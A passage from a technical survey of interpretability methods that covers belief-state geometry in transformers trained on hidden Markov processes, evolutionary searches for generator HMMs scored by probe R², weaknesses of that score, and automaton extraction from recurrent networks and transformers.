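In the second, they replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. This makes the beliefs depend on each other, because the observer doesn't know whether a given token is genuine. Suppose two fair hidden bits determine one of four tokens and ε is 0.5. After the observer sees the token for 11, the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625. Each bit separately has a 0.75 chance of being 1, and the product of those chances is only 0.5625. The product is too low because it ignores that the token's values for the two bits are probably either both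 right or both unreliable.

Even so, at every noise level tested, the transformers first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to that number with ε = 0.2, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and made better predictions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards factoring. Another possible explanation is that training picks up the strongest regularities first, which in this data are the separate factors.

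Vanilla RNNs and LSTMs gave less clear results. A linear map could recover every factor, and the activations were closer to the factored prediction than the joint one. But in wider networks the variance was spread more smoothly over the dimensions, which would make a search that counts dimensions harder to interpret. Because each factor is a Mess3 or Bloch Walk process, these experiments can't show whether the networks keep more information than the next forecast requires.

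### One source out of several

In a product of factors, all the parts are active at once, whereas in a mixture, each sequence comes from one of several sources throughout. Training text is partly like a mixture, since a document may be a forum thread or an instruction manual but is rarely both. Ray and colleagues build a mixture by placing the sources' transition matrices in blocks along the diagonal of a larger matrix and filling the rest with zeros, so the process can never move from one source to another.

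The observer has to infer which source is active as well as that source's current state. With two sources, the belief has the form

```
b = (w_A b_A, w_B b_B),   w_A + w_B = 1
```

Here w_A is the probability that source A is active, and b_A is the belief about A's state if A is active. Suppose w_A is 0.8 and b_A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The first three entries of b are then (0.68, 0.06, 0.06). As evidence against A accumulates, w_A falls and the triangle of beliefs about A shrinks towards the origin. The triangles for all values of w_A together form a solid cone with its tip at the origin. For two Mess3 sources, a fractal fills each cone.

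A mixture of five three-state sources would have 15 hidden states, and an observer's beliefs about them would vary in 14 dimensions. But after enough context, the observer is usually almost certain of the source, and only two of those dimensions still matter. A method that pools activations from every position in a sequence will therefore find many more dimensions than one that uses only late positions.

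Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on two Mess3 sources with different settings but the same three symbols. A linear map from the residual stream recovered the beliefs over the six states on held-out contexts with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. This result is better evidence that the network represents beliefs than results from a single Mess3 process. The beliefs vary in five dimensions and the next-symbol forecast in only two, so the network evidently kept information beyond what it needed to predict the next symbol.

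Instead of using the cones, a network could store w_A separately from full-sized versions of b_A and b_B, and would still need only five dimensions. A linear probe for the cones could fail on such a network, because the probe would have to multiply w_A by b_A. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction assumes linear updates (apart from the final division) and a linear readout of probabilities. They found that the cones appeared most cleanly when the initial weights were small.

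A mixture can also show in a network's predictions. Simplex considered 29 coins with evenly spaced biases, including one fair coin. Before the first flip, the best forecast is a 50 per cent chance of heads, which is correct for the fair coin. If the first flip is heads, the forecast rises to about 66 per cent, because coins biased towards heads have become more likely. Predictions for the fair coin therefore get worse before they get better, both in theory and in trained networks. A model with a single source and no memory would not be expected to show this pattern.

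Mixtures suit cases where the kind of document stays fixed, and factors suit cases where several things vary together. A realistic model might need both. A switching dynamical system is another option if the regime can change partway through and the goal is to study how the activations themselves move.

### What no search can settle

Even within the right class, the data don't determine a unique set of matrices. Renaming state 1 as state 2 obviously changes nothing. More generally, take any invertible matrix M and make these replacements:

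```
η′ = ηM      T′^(z) = M⁻¹ T^(z) M      1′ = M⁻¹ 1
```

In the formula for the probability of a sequence, every M now stands next to an M⁻¹ and cancels:

```
η′ T′^(z₁) T′^(z₂) 1′ = ηM · M⁻¹T^(z₁)M · M⁻¹T^(z₂)M · M⁻¹1
                      = η T^(z₁) T^(z₂) 1
```

The new model gives every sequence the same probability as the old one. Renaming the states is the special case in which M only reorders the coordinates.

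This freedom remains even if we require an ordinary HMM with as few states as possible. One example is Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, when the rows of M⁻¹ are (1.04, −0.02, −0.02), (−0.02, 1.04, −0.02) and (−0.02, −0.02, 1.04). The new matrices have no negative entries, so they define another proper three-state HMM, which produces data with the same distribution as the original. Both HMMs stay in their current state with probability 0.9, but the probability that the next symbol is 0 from state 1 is about 0.799 in the new HMM and 0.7725 in the original.

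The rows of M⁻¹ are the corners of a slightly larger triangle around the same fractal. The corners of such a triangle are the hidden states, and the data determine the fractal but do not fully determine the triangle. The same ambiguity remains when a researcher finds the fractal in a network's activations, because the affine map from activations to beliefs can include M.

Several things can still be recovered, including the process itself, meaning the probability of every sequence. Riechers and Elliott show how to check whether two models generate the same process, even if one is classical and the other quantum. For two models with at most three dimensions each, it is enough to compare the probabilities of all five-symbol sequences. Mess3 has three symbols, so there are 243 such sequences.

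The number of dimensions in the smallest GHMM can also be recovered. It equals the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a table with a row for every history, a column for every possible future, and the probability of that future given that history in each cell. The rank is 3 for Mess3, and splitting a hidden state into copies doesn't change it. It is also 3 for the Bloch Walk, even though an HMM for that process would need infinitely many states, so the rank gives only a lower limit on the size of an HMM. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the table from samples, and noise makes it hard to tell whether a dimension with a small effect is real.

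Finally, the geometry of the smallest model is recoverable up to an affine map, which preserves straight lines, midpoints and the number of dimensions, but not distances or angles. The right angles that Shai and colleagues found between factors therefore depend on how the network stores its beliefs, and the process alone would not determine them. A search can use such facts to choose among equivalent descriptions. For example, a general M would mix the five factors together, and the right angles in the activations could help separate them again.

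## Searching for the generator with evolutionary algorithms

A linear probe needs labels from a generator, but that generator can be a guess. A researcher can propose an HMM, compute the beliefs it implies, check how well the activations fit them and then improve the guess. Lu and Bowman (2024), in *compmech-bowman-lu*, built such a search at a three-day hackathon that Simplex ran in June 2024 with PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation. The project won first prize and appears to be the first direct attempt to recover an HMM from a transformer's activations without using the correct beliefs.

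### The loop

The search covers Mess3 processes, so each candidate is a pair of values for α and x. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and improves it by trial and error:

1. Propose values for α and x, which fix the three transition matrices.
2. Compute the belief that these matrices imply for every context.
3. Fit a linear probe from the network's activations to those beliefs.
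4. Use the probe's R² as the candidate's fitness.
5. Keep the fittest candidates, change their values slightly at random (mutation) to make new ones, and return to step 2.

If a_c is the activation for context c and b_c(α, x) is the candidate's belief for it, the fitness is

```
                 min over W, k of  Σ_c ‖ W a_c + k − b_c(α, x) ‖²
R²(α, x) = 1 −  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────
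                       Σ_c ‖ b_c(α, x) − b̄(α, x) ‖²
```

where b̄ is the candidate's average belief. The true hidden states don't appear anywhere in this formula. The denominator depends on the candidate, so R² ignores the overall size of the belief geometry. If one candidate's beliefs all lie half as far from their average as another's, in the same directions, the two get the same score.

Step 2 takes little compute for small processes. Each belief requires one update from the belief for the context one symbol shorter, so the 88,572 contexts of up to ten symbols need 88,572 updates with a three-by-three matrix. Step 3 can also take little compute, because the activations are the same for every candidate. With ordinary least squares, a program can do the slow part of the regression once and reuse the result.

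Lu and Bowman used two transformers that had learned Mess3, one with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 and the other with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. Before running the evolutionary search, they mapped the fitness over a grid of settings. They computed the beliefs for every possible input sequence and trained a new probe for each setting and network. R² had roughly a single peak, close to the settings that had generated the network's training data. The evolutionary search then approximately recovered the original HMM.

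It is unclear how close the approximation is. The repository's summary gives no recovered values, R² scores or number of candidates tried, and the technical report it accompanies does not appear to be publicly available.

Before the search began, Lu and Bowman also fixed the number of states, the equal chances of jumping to either other state, and the pairing of each state with its own most likely symbol. That left only two numbers to find, and almost any optimizer would find them on a smooth surface with one peak. The shape of the surface is therefore more informative than the search's success, because it suggests that activations can distinguish one Mess3 process from another.

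Comparing this result with the same search on an untrained network would make it easier to interpret. Some candidate will always score highest, even on a network with random weights, and Abdullah X's small untrained networks gave high R² scores for beliefs. If the untrained network's scores peaked in the same place, the peak would reflect the input sequences and the network's design more than anything the network had learned.

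### Wrong models that score well

The rest of this subsection examines how far R² can be trusted as a reward. The argument uses only the Mess3 matrices, and a reader can check it by hand. It doesn't come from Lu and Bowman or any other published source.

The observer begins with a uniform belief, so after a single 0 its belief is (α, β, β), whatever the value of x. The other two symbols give the same numbers in a different order. These three beliefs form an equilateral triangle around the center of the simplex. Changing α resizes the triangle, and turns it over if α falls below 1/3, but a linear probe can undo both changes. Every candidate therefore gets the same R² on one-symbol contexts, except when α is exactly 1/3. The symbols then carry no information, so the belief never changes and R² is undefined.

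Longer contexts do distinguish the candidates, but the difference grows slowly with length. Suppose a layer holds only the exact beliefs for one of Lu and Bowman's two processes, and the search tries the other process's settings. Both processes treat the three symbols alike, so the best linear map can only rescale the triangle. R² is then the squared correlation between the two sets of beliefs, measured from the triangle's center. With all contexts weighted equally, R² is 0.992 for the nine contexts of two symbols and 0.958 for the 27 contexts of three symbols.

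These scores are high for a badly wrong candidate. One process stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and their symbols differ greatly in reliability. The differences in score among nearby candidates would be much smaller. A search can still use these differences if it runs every context, as Lu and Bowman could, because that leaves no sampling error. With a large vocabulary, the researcher has to sample contexts, and the sampling noise could easily be larger than the differences.

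A wrong model can also earn a higher reward than the true one. At x = 1/3, the process is equally likely to be in any state after each step, wherever it was before. The observer's belief then depends only on the last symbol, so all 88,572 contexts share three beliefs. The residual stream begins with a vector for the current token, and a layer that still encodes that token linearly will give this candidate an R² of 1, regardless of which process generated the training data. If the same layer also encodes the correct beliefs, but with any imperfection, the true candidate will have a lower R².

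The same thing happens at α = 1 for any x above zero. Each symbol then reveals the state completely, so the belief jumps to the corner for the most recent symbol. The degenerate candidates therefore lie along two whole edges of the search space.

If a layer held only the exact beliefs, a candidate that remembers only the last symbol would score much lower on three-symbol contexts, at about 0.69 for the process with α = 0.85 and 0.78 for the one with α = 0.6. Lu and Bowman found peaks near the true settings, which suggests that the last symbol did not dominate the activations they used, at least over the range of settings they tried. A search on an earlier layer might give a different result.

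Another wrong optimum arises between attention and the MLP, where Piotrowski and colleagues found a sum of separate contributions from past symbols. When α is only slightly above 1/3, each symbol barely changes the belief, so the exact update is almost the same as adding small corrections that shrink by a factor of 1−3x per step. The resulting beliefs form a tiny copy of the figure that the sum produces, and R² does not depend on size. For a layer that holds this sum for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the true settings score about 0.98 on three-symbol contexts, while a candidate with the same x and α = 0.34 scores almost exactly 1. The search would return nearly the right rule for moving between states, but with symbols that carry almost no information about the state.

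### Repairing the reward

The simplest repair is to require good predictions as well as a good fit. Every candidate HMM gives a forecast for the next symbol, which the search can compare with the network's own forecast:

```
score = R² − c · average KL(network's forecast ‖ candidate's forecast)
```

Here c is the weight of the second term. A candidate with x = 1/3 always gives each symbol a probability of one third. If the network's forecasts are correct for α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the candidate's forecast after a single symbol is about 0.24 nats worse. The candidate with α = 0.34 also gives each symbol a probability of nearly one third every time, so it fails too.

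The edge at α = 1 is harder to rule out. With x at about 0.163, a candidate on this edge gives the correct forecast after any single symbol and is wrong only on longer contexts. The true probability of another 0 is about 0.76 after 00 and 0.50 after 10, but the candidate gives 0.67 in both cases. Its average penalty on two-symbol contexts is only about 0.04 nats, so c must be large enough for that penalty to matter.

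Adding this term also changes what a researcher can conclude from a successful search. If forecasts alone would have selected the same candidate, the activations contributed nothing to the choice. The researcher should therefore also run the search with each term alone.

The program can also penalize candidates that lose detail. It can group contexts to which the candidate assigns the same or nearly the same belief, and lower the candidate's score when the network's predictions vary within a group. If the network predicts perfectly, the true model has no such variation, but a model that uses only the last symbol has a lot. This penalty doesn't lower the score of models that are too detailed, so a general search would also need a penalty for extra states.

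Running the regression in both directions works in a similar way. A model with only three beliefs can't predict how activations differ among contexts that end in the same symbol. The true model won't predict the activations perfectly either, because they can hold information outside the belief, such as the position in the sequence. The score for predicting activations from beliefs is therefore useful for comparing candidates, but 1 shouldn't be the target. The score also doesn't help distinguish Lu and Bowman's two processes if the layer holds only exact beliefs, because the squared correlation is the same in both directions.

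Replacing R² with the mean squared error, which Lu and Bowman's code also prints, would make the problem worse, because a candidate with α = 1/3 has the same belief for every context and a probe can match it with zero error. Dai and colleagues report both measures because a probe can have almost no error and still get a low or undefined R² when the target hardly varies. They also found that R² followed a different pattern across layers when the context had only four symbols, and attributed this to the lack of variety in the beliefs.

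Finally, the test contexts should be long and should differ from the fitted ones in their recent symbols. Holding out every context that ends in certain four-symbol strings would be a stricter test than a random split. Another option is to fit on short contexts and test on long ones, but a transformer's activations also encode position, so even the true model might do badly at positions the probe was not fitted on.

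### More states and symbols

Mess3 needs only two parameters because it is so symmetrical. Dai and colleagues count M² + MN parameters for a general HMM with M states and N symbols, where the state alone determines the symbol probabilities. Each row of probabilities must sum to 1, so only M(M + N − 2) of these are free. If the symbol can depend on both the old state and the new one, the HMM has a separate matrix for each symbol and M(MN − 1) free parameters.

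The last row below uses the size of an HMM of English text trained in *Optimizing Hidden Markov Language Models* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025).

| HMM | States | Symbols | Free numbers if the state determines symbol probabilities | Free numbers with a separate matrix per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 as Lu and Bowman searched it | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |
| General HMM of the same size | 3 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
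| Largest HMMs in the tests by Dai and colleagues | 12 | 24 | 408 | 3,444 |
| English text | 512 | 32,000 | 16.6 million | 8.4 billion |

The landscape is also more complicated in a general search, because any renaming of the states gives an equally good candidate. Three states give six equivalent peaks, and ten give more than 3.6 million. The Mess3 family doesn't have these duplicates because state 1 always favors symbol 0, which fixes the names of the states.

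Differences in state naming are a particular problem for evolutionary algorithms that use crossover, which combines two parents to make a new candidate. Suppose both parents describe Mess3 perfectly with α = 0.85, but one has swapped the names of states 1 and 2. If crossover averages the parents, both of these states in the child emit 0 with probability 0.4625 and 1 with probability 0.4625, so they are no longer distinguishable.

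A general search also reintroduces the ambiguity between different HMMs that generate the same process. The slightly larger triangle around the Mess3 fractal gives an HMM with the same R² and forecasts as the original, so none of the repairs would distinguish them. Lu and Bowman's search couldn't return that HMM because it isn't a Mess3 HMM.

### Grid search and gradient descent

With two parameters, a grid search is the obvious alternative. Trying 50 values of each takes 2,500 probes, about as many as an evolutionary search with 50 candidates per generation and 50 generations. The grid also shows the entire surface, including any second peak or flat edge, which an evolutionary search could miss. But the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A general three-state HMM has 12 parameters, so even 20 values of each would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ probes.

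Gradient descent handles large numbers of parameters much better than evolutionary algorithms do. The belief update consists of multiplications, additions and a division, and the best linear probe has an exact formula, so a program can calculate how R² changes with every parameter at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating one candidate. Renamed states are less of a problem because gradient descent adjusts a single candidate to increase R² and never averages two.

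Gradient ascent can still stop at a local peak, and it would climb towards a degenerate optimum as readily as an evolutionary algorithm. Researchers also can't use gradients to decide whether to add a state, since the number of states is an integer. They can instead run gradient ascent separately for each number of states, or use evolution for that part of the problem.

*Evolving the Structure of Hidden Markov Models* (Won, Prügel-Bennett and Krogh, 2006) used a genetic algorithm to search for the structure of an HMM for biological sequences, and a standard fitting method to set its probabilities. The resulting model for finding promoters and coding regions in the bacterium *C. jejuni* discriminated better than a published handmade one. The same approach might suit activations, with an evolutionary algorithm used to select the states and allowed transitions, and gradient-based fitting used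 to set the numerical parameters.

### Fitting the tokens alone

A researcher who has the training sequences doesn't need activations to fit a hidden Markov model (HMM). The usual method is the Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the transition and symbol probabilities, then uses the whole sequence to estimate how likely each hidden state is at each step. It updates the probabilities to match those estimates and repeats. No round makes the observed sequence less probable under the model, but the result depends on the first guess.

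Baum–Welch is a strong baseline on small HMMs. Dai and colleagues gave it the correct number of states, ten random starts and up to 200 rounds per start. For HMMs with four states, it predicted well even from very short sequences, whereas pretrained language models needed longer ones. Its accuracy was less stable when the symbols were unreliable. These results show that a toy process can often be modelled without examining a network's internals, although good predictions don't prove that Baum–Welch found the original probabilities.

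Dai and colleagues also tested spectral methods, which estimate the update rules directly from counts of single symbols, pairs and triples. These methods avoid the repeated guessing and its local optima, but they need more data to get reliable counts of triples.

Larger HMMs are much harder to fit. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained HMMs with 512 states on 500 million tokens of text. In preliminary experiments, a form of gradient descent trained faster than Baum–Welch and reached a lower perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens. Still, an ordinary HMM with random starting values reached a perplexity of about 540. Writing its transition and emission matrices as products of smaller matrices lowered this to about 348. Adding states to the ordinary HMM often made the result worse, although a larger HMM can represent anything a smaller one can.

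Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also used a neural network to choose the starting point. They ran text through a language model, grouped the vectors for its tokens into as many clusters as the HMM had states, and treated each cluster as a hidden state for the first part of training. They then continued training the HMM on the tokens alone. In one version this lowered the perplexity from 365 to 317. So a network's activations can help a search avoid poor local optima even when the final objective doesn't use the activations.

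But much of the benefit didn't depend on what the network had learned. A language model with random weights also helped, though less, and a model trained on 2 trillion tokens was no more useful than a smaller model trained on 500 billion. Keeping the cluster labels throughout training gave a worse result than never using them, so the clusters were a useful first guess but not the best hidden states for predicting text.

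An HMM fitted to tokens describes the text, whereas one fitted to activations is meant to describe the network. If the network predicts its generator perfectly and represents the beliefs linearly, the two HMMs should describe the same process, though possibly in different but equivalent forms. They can differ when the network uses a shortcut, as Qwen appeared to when it relied on a limited window of recent symbols. Activations are most useful in those cases, because the tokens contain no information about the shortcut. A test on a well-trained toy transformer can't show this advantage, because both methods should give the same answer there.

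Lu and Bowman don't report a token-only baseline in the repository's summary. With one, a reader could tell whether the activations made the search faster or more accurate, or were just another way to find an HMM that the sequences already determined.

### Evolving programs

More recent evolutionary systems search over computer programs instead of lists of numbers. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the model then builds on the better programs. Such a system could propose a whole update rule for activations, including the number of states and how they interact. No published work appears to have used evolutionary or LLM-guided program search in this way since Lu and Bowman's project.

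Evolutionary methods have worked on related problems. *EVIL* (2026) evolves readable programs that make inferences about event sequences and time series from the observed data, without examining a network. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) searches for better ways to run trained transformers while keeping their weights fixed, but doesn't try to explain their activations.

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to this problem in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*. They studied networks that plan routes, such as the shortest tour of a set of cities. A language model wrote and revised a collection of small decision rules, and a trained component set each rule's weight at each step. The reward was agreement with the original network's choices, measured by KL divergence. The resulting programs closely matched those choices, but Duan and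 colleagues note that this kind of imitation explains behavior, not the mechanism behind it. On problems larger than those in training, the imitations of one network did better than the network itself, so they evidently don't compute the same thing as the network in general.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a way to rewrite small trained transformers as readable programs, in a programming language designed to mirror the transformer's operations. The method has worked for simple algorithmic and formal-language tasks. It starts from the network's structure, whereas an evolutionary search would start from guesses about the generator.

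A language model may not add much when the problem consists only of choosing numbers. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several searches on five-dimensional test functions, with 100 evaluations each. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate, reached an average normalized error of 0.229. A language model that saw only the best previous candidates reached 0.473. Combining the language model with the statistical model gave 0.195, a modest improvement over Bayesian optimization alone, given standard errors of more than 0.04. Wu and colleagues left the search for programs to future work.

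A search over programs would also make the weaknesses of R² easier to exploit. A Mess3 search can reach a last-symbol model only by moving to particular values of α or x, but a program that returns the last symbol takes one line of code. That program would get a perfect score on any layer that still encodes the current token. A slightly longer program could return the last eight symbols and fit a layer that holds a window of recent history, despite having no hidden state. A program search on activations will need a reward that scores the program's predictions and penalizes the amount of history it keeps.

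## Turning clusters of hidden states into automata

Lu and Bowman's search started from a guessed generator and checked it against the activations. An older method starts from the activations themselves. The researcher runs the network on many sequences, groups similar activations, counts how often each symbol leads from one group to another, and merges groups that behave alike. If this works, it produces an automaton that nobody had to propose in advance.

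The method suits recurrent networks best because the hidden vector is all they carry from one step to the next. The new vector depends only on the previous vector and the incoming symbol, just as an automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the incoming symbol.

### From hidden vectors to a two-state machine

In the parity task, a network reads 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. A recurrent network with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, can do this perfectly with hand-picked weights:

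```
h₁′ = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂ + x)
h₂′ = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂ + x − 1)
output = h₁′ − 2h₂′
```

Here x is the incoming symbol and the primes mark the new values. Starting from (0, 0), the string 1101 takes the hidden vector to (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1. However long the string is, the network only ever visits three vectors:

| Hidden vector | Output | Next vector after a 0 | Next vector after a 1 |
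|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Treating each vector as a state gives an automaton with three states. But (0, 0) and (2, 1) have the same output and lead to the same vectors, so no later input can distinguish them. Merging them leaves a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", which changes state only when it reads a 1. The merging rule is much like the one that defines the causal states of an ε-machine.

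In a trained network, the vectors would be scattered around such points, so the researcher has to group them first. It is safer to start with too many clusters and merge them by behavior than to start with the expected number of states. Parity has two states, but on random input the best two k-means clusters put (0, 0) together with (1, 0), because these are the closest points, and so mix even with odd. With three clusters, k-means would separate the points correctly, and the merging step would reduce them to two states.

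The transitions would also reveal the mistake. A 1 sometimes leads from the mixed cluster back to itself and sometimes to (2, 1). A deterministic automaton allows only one destination for each symbol from each state, so the researcher would know to split the cluster.

### Queries and counterexamples

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland compared simple recurrent networks with finite automata in 1989. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), Giles and colleagues were the first to turn clusters of hidden vectors into the states of an automaton, in the early 1990s, and Omlin and Giles continued this work in 1996. The method recovered the correct automata for small artificial languages such as the Tomita grammars, seven rules for strings of 0s and 1s that are still a standard test. One of them forbids three 0s in a row. Also in 1996,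 Casey proved that a recurrent network that robustly learns such a language must organize its hidden vectors to correspond to the language's automaton.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used the L* algorithm to choose which strings to run. L* uses membership queries, which check whether the network accepts a given string, and equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed automaton always agrees with the network and return a counterexample if it doesn't. For parity, L* can propose the correct automaton after five membership queries, on the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The network gives the same answer for 10 as for 1, and the same answer for 0 and 11 as for the empty string, so two states appear to be enough.

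Learning an automaton is much easier when the algorithm can choose the strings. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but with both membership and equivalence queries, L* takes time polynomial in the number of states.

Nobody can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many strings. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) describes how Weiss and colleagues dealt with this. Their program divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats the regions as the states of a second automaton. It then explores this automaton and the proposed one side by side. If the network and the proposed automaton give different outputs for a string, that string is a counterexample. If one region corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton, the program splits the region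 with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two sets of points. The program adds a region only when it finds a conflict, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of regions.

### States that merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, used automaton extraction to follow how a network learns parity. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They treated each string's hidden vector as a state, and merged two states if their vectors were closer than 1 per cent of the vectors' standard deviation.

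The automaton had few states at first because the small initial weights kept all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, so the network had in effect memorized the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed. From then on, the network was correct on strings of every length van Rossem and Saxe tried, up to 10,000 symbols.

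They explain the merging by how gradient descent reduces error. Suppose two strings require the same output after every continuation, and the network is right about one but wrong about the other. Similar vectors give similar outputs, so moving the second string's vector towards the first's improves the prediction. In their theory, a pair can merge only if both strings require the same output after every continuation, both are long enough, there is enough training data, and the initial weights are small. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged met the first condition.

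Many pairs that agreed did not merge, so the final automaton still had redundant states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for merging states that no input can distinguish, reduced it to the expected two states. Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on tasks generated from random automata with up to seven states.

A fixed distance threshold can be misleading, because the number of states would also fall if all the vectors moved closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled this out by showing that the average distance between vectors never decreased during training. In their experiments, even the memorizing network yielded an automaton that fit all the training strings, so an extracted automaton needs testing on longer strings than the ones used to build it.

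### Distances, clusters and thresholds

In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) learn an automaton passively, meaning from a fixed set of recorded runs and without queries. Their algorithm first builds a prefix tree, in which strings share the states of their common prefix. This tree has far too many states, so the algorithm merges pairs whose hidden vectors are closer than a chosen threshold, but never merges an accepting state with a rejecting one.

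Slimi and colleagues use cosine distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 and depends on the angle between two vectors but not their lengths. In the hand-built parity network, (1, 0) and (2, 1) are only about 0.11 apart although one is odd and the other even, and the distance from (0, 0) is undefined. Their algorithm would still keep odd and even apart because the outputs differ. On tasks where the output doesn't reveal the state, the algorithm would often lack this safeguard, and its result would depend much more on the distance measure and threshold.

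On networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, the algorithm produced automata with one to four states that agreed with the network on every test string. Slimi and colleagues then replaced the 0s and 1s with real numbers between −10 and 10, using rules that depend only on whether each number is negative, and agreement was again perfect. However, the researcher has to decide in advance how to divide the numbers into ranges. If the ranges are too broad, two runs can pass through the same ranges but end with different answers. The researcher can then tell that a finer division is needed.

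Ginn and colleagues used clustering to extract finite-state transducers, which are automata that also write output as they read, from networks trained on real linguistic data. The tasks were to inflect words (turning "run" into "runs"), convert spelling to pronunciation, and modernize historical spellings. For each dataset, they trained a small recurrent network, ran it on the training words and many synthetic ones, and grouped the hidden vectors with k-means into at least 50 clusters.

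Noise makes it harder to decide when to split a cluster. Ginn and colleagues split a cluster if one symbol led from it to two destinations and both transitions occurred more often than a set threshold. They fitted a classifier to separate the vectors. They discarded rarer transitions as errors, and finally merged equivalent states. They chose the number of clusters and the threshold by testing the finished transducers on held-out words, which is useful when there are no state labels because it requires only the correct outputs. They also tried DBSCAN and OPTICS, which group points by density and don't need the number of clusters in advance, but found no clear benefit.

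Median accuracy for inflection across 22 languages was about 80 per cent. Hand-written transducers reached about 95 per cent, and OSTIA, a classical algorithm that learns from the word pairs alone, reached about 8 per cent. For pronunciation, the median was only about 28 per cent, partly because the correct output can depend on letters the network hasn't read yet. For example, the "c" in "cat" and "cent" sounds different because of the letter that follows.

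For Cebuano inflection, the extracted transducer was as accurate as the handwritten one, at 86.5 per cent, but it had 280 states instead of 30. Ginn and colleagues had already merged equivalent states, so the extra ones must behave differently on at least some strings. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee states that a person would recognize.

These networks were also easier to convert than most. Ginn and colleagues cared more about getting accurate transducers than about explaining ordinary networks, so they added a training penalty that encourages automaton-like behavior. They also avoided LSTMs and GRUs, which have extra gates and memory, because earlier researchers had found it much harder to extract accurate automata from them.

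### Why transformers are harder

A transformer's activation at each position depends on activations at all earlier positions, rather than on a single vector carried forward from the previous one. A researcher can still group the activations and count how often each group follows another, but can't compute the next activation from one activation and the next symbol alone.

A transformer may not represent the automaton's intermediate states at all. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that finds an automaton's final answer by combining symbols in a binary tree. To find the parity of eight bits, for example, it could combine them into four pairs, then two groups of four, and finally the whole string. It never has to compute the parity of the first five bits. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The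 construction proves that such a transformer can exist, but not that training produces one.

Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer must still represent the state somewhere if it gives the right answer after every symbol. They used the activations just before the final output and treated the whole network as a function from a string to a state. Their transformers had one layer and a 16-dimensional residual stream, and learned from 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. The researchers adapted the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract Moore machines, which are automata with an output for each state.

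For five of the seven languages, they recovered the correct automaton from all three networks they trained, and for the other two, including parity, from two of the three. But the networks were trained to output the correct automaton's state, so these results provide little evidence about whether a method could find states that nobody had labelled.

The parity result is also less impressive than it looks. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and at the end of 100-symbol strings they did no better than chance. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time at that point. The extraction had found the correct machine because it compared machine and transformer on short strings, where the transformers still answered correctly. Finding the intended automaton is therefore not enough to show that the network implements it.

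Extraction can be more informative when a network has learned the wrong rule. Adriaensen and Maene trained other transformers only on strings that belong to the language, so the networks never saw what should happen after a forbidden symbol. For the language of strings that start with a 1, none of the extracted machines was the intended one, because they lacked the state for strings that had already broken the rule. All of them still agreed perfectly with their networks on the test strings.

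In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and final-layer activations, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. The automaton agreed with the transformer on 95 to 100 per cent of strings for each of the 11 languages the transformer had learned, and on 69 to 76 per cent for the four it had failed to learn.

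Parity was again an exception. The transformer was right about half the time, and the recurrent network agreed with it about half the time, yet the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6 per cent of strings. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the automaton could match the transformer so much better than the network it came from. If the transformer gave nearly the same answer to every string, a one-state automaton could match it, and the high score would mean very little.

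Where the transformer failed to learn the rule, some automata had about 30 states, while the correct rule needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer memorized particular sequences. But Adriaensen and Maene also got large automata from networks that failed on long strings, because L* keeps adding states to explain every inconsistency until it runs out of time. They also object that the states in Zhang and colleagues' automata come from the recurrent network, which may reach the transformer's answers in a different way.

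Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging states in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, which works like subtraction on a clock face. The activations showed no clear merging, but the attention patterns first separated and then merged, much like the hidden vectors of the recurrent network. However, the number of states they counted depended heavily on the distance threshold. With a threshold much larger or smaller than the one they chose, they counted either a single state or the maximum number throughout training.

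### Recurring chunks

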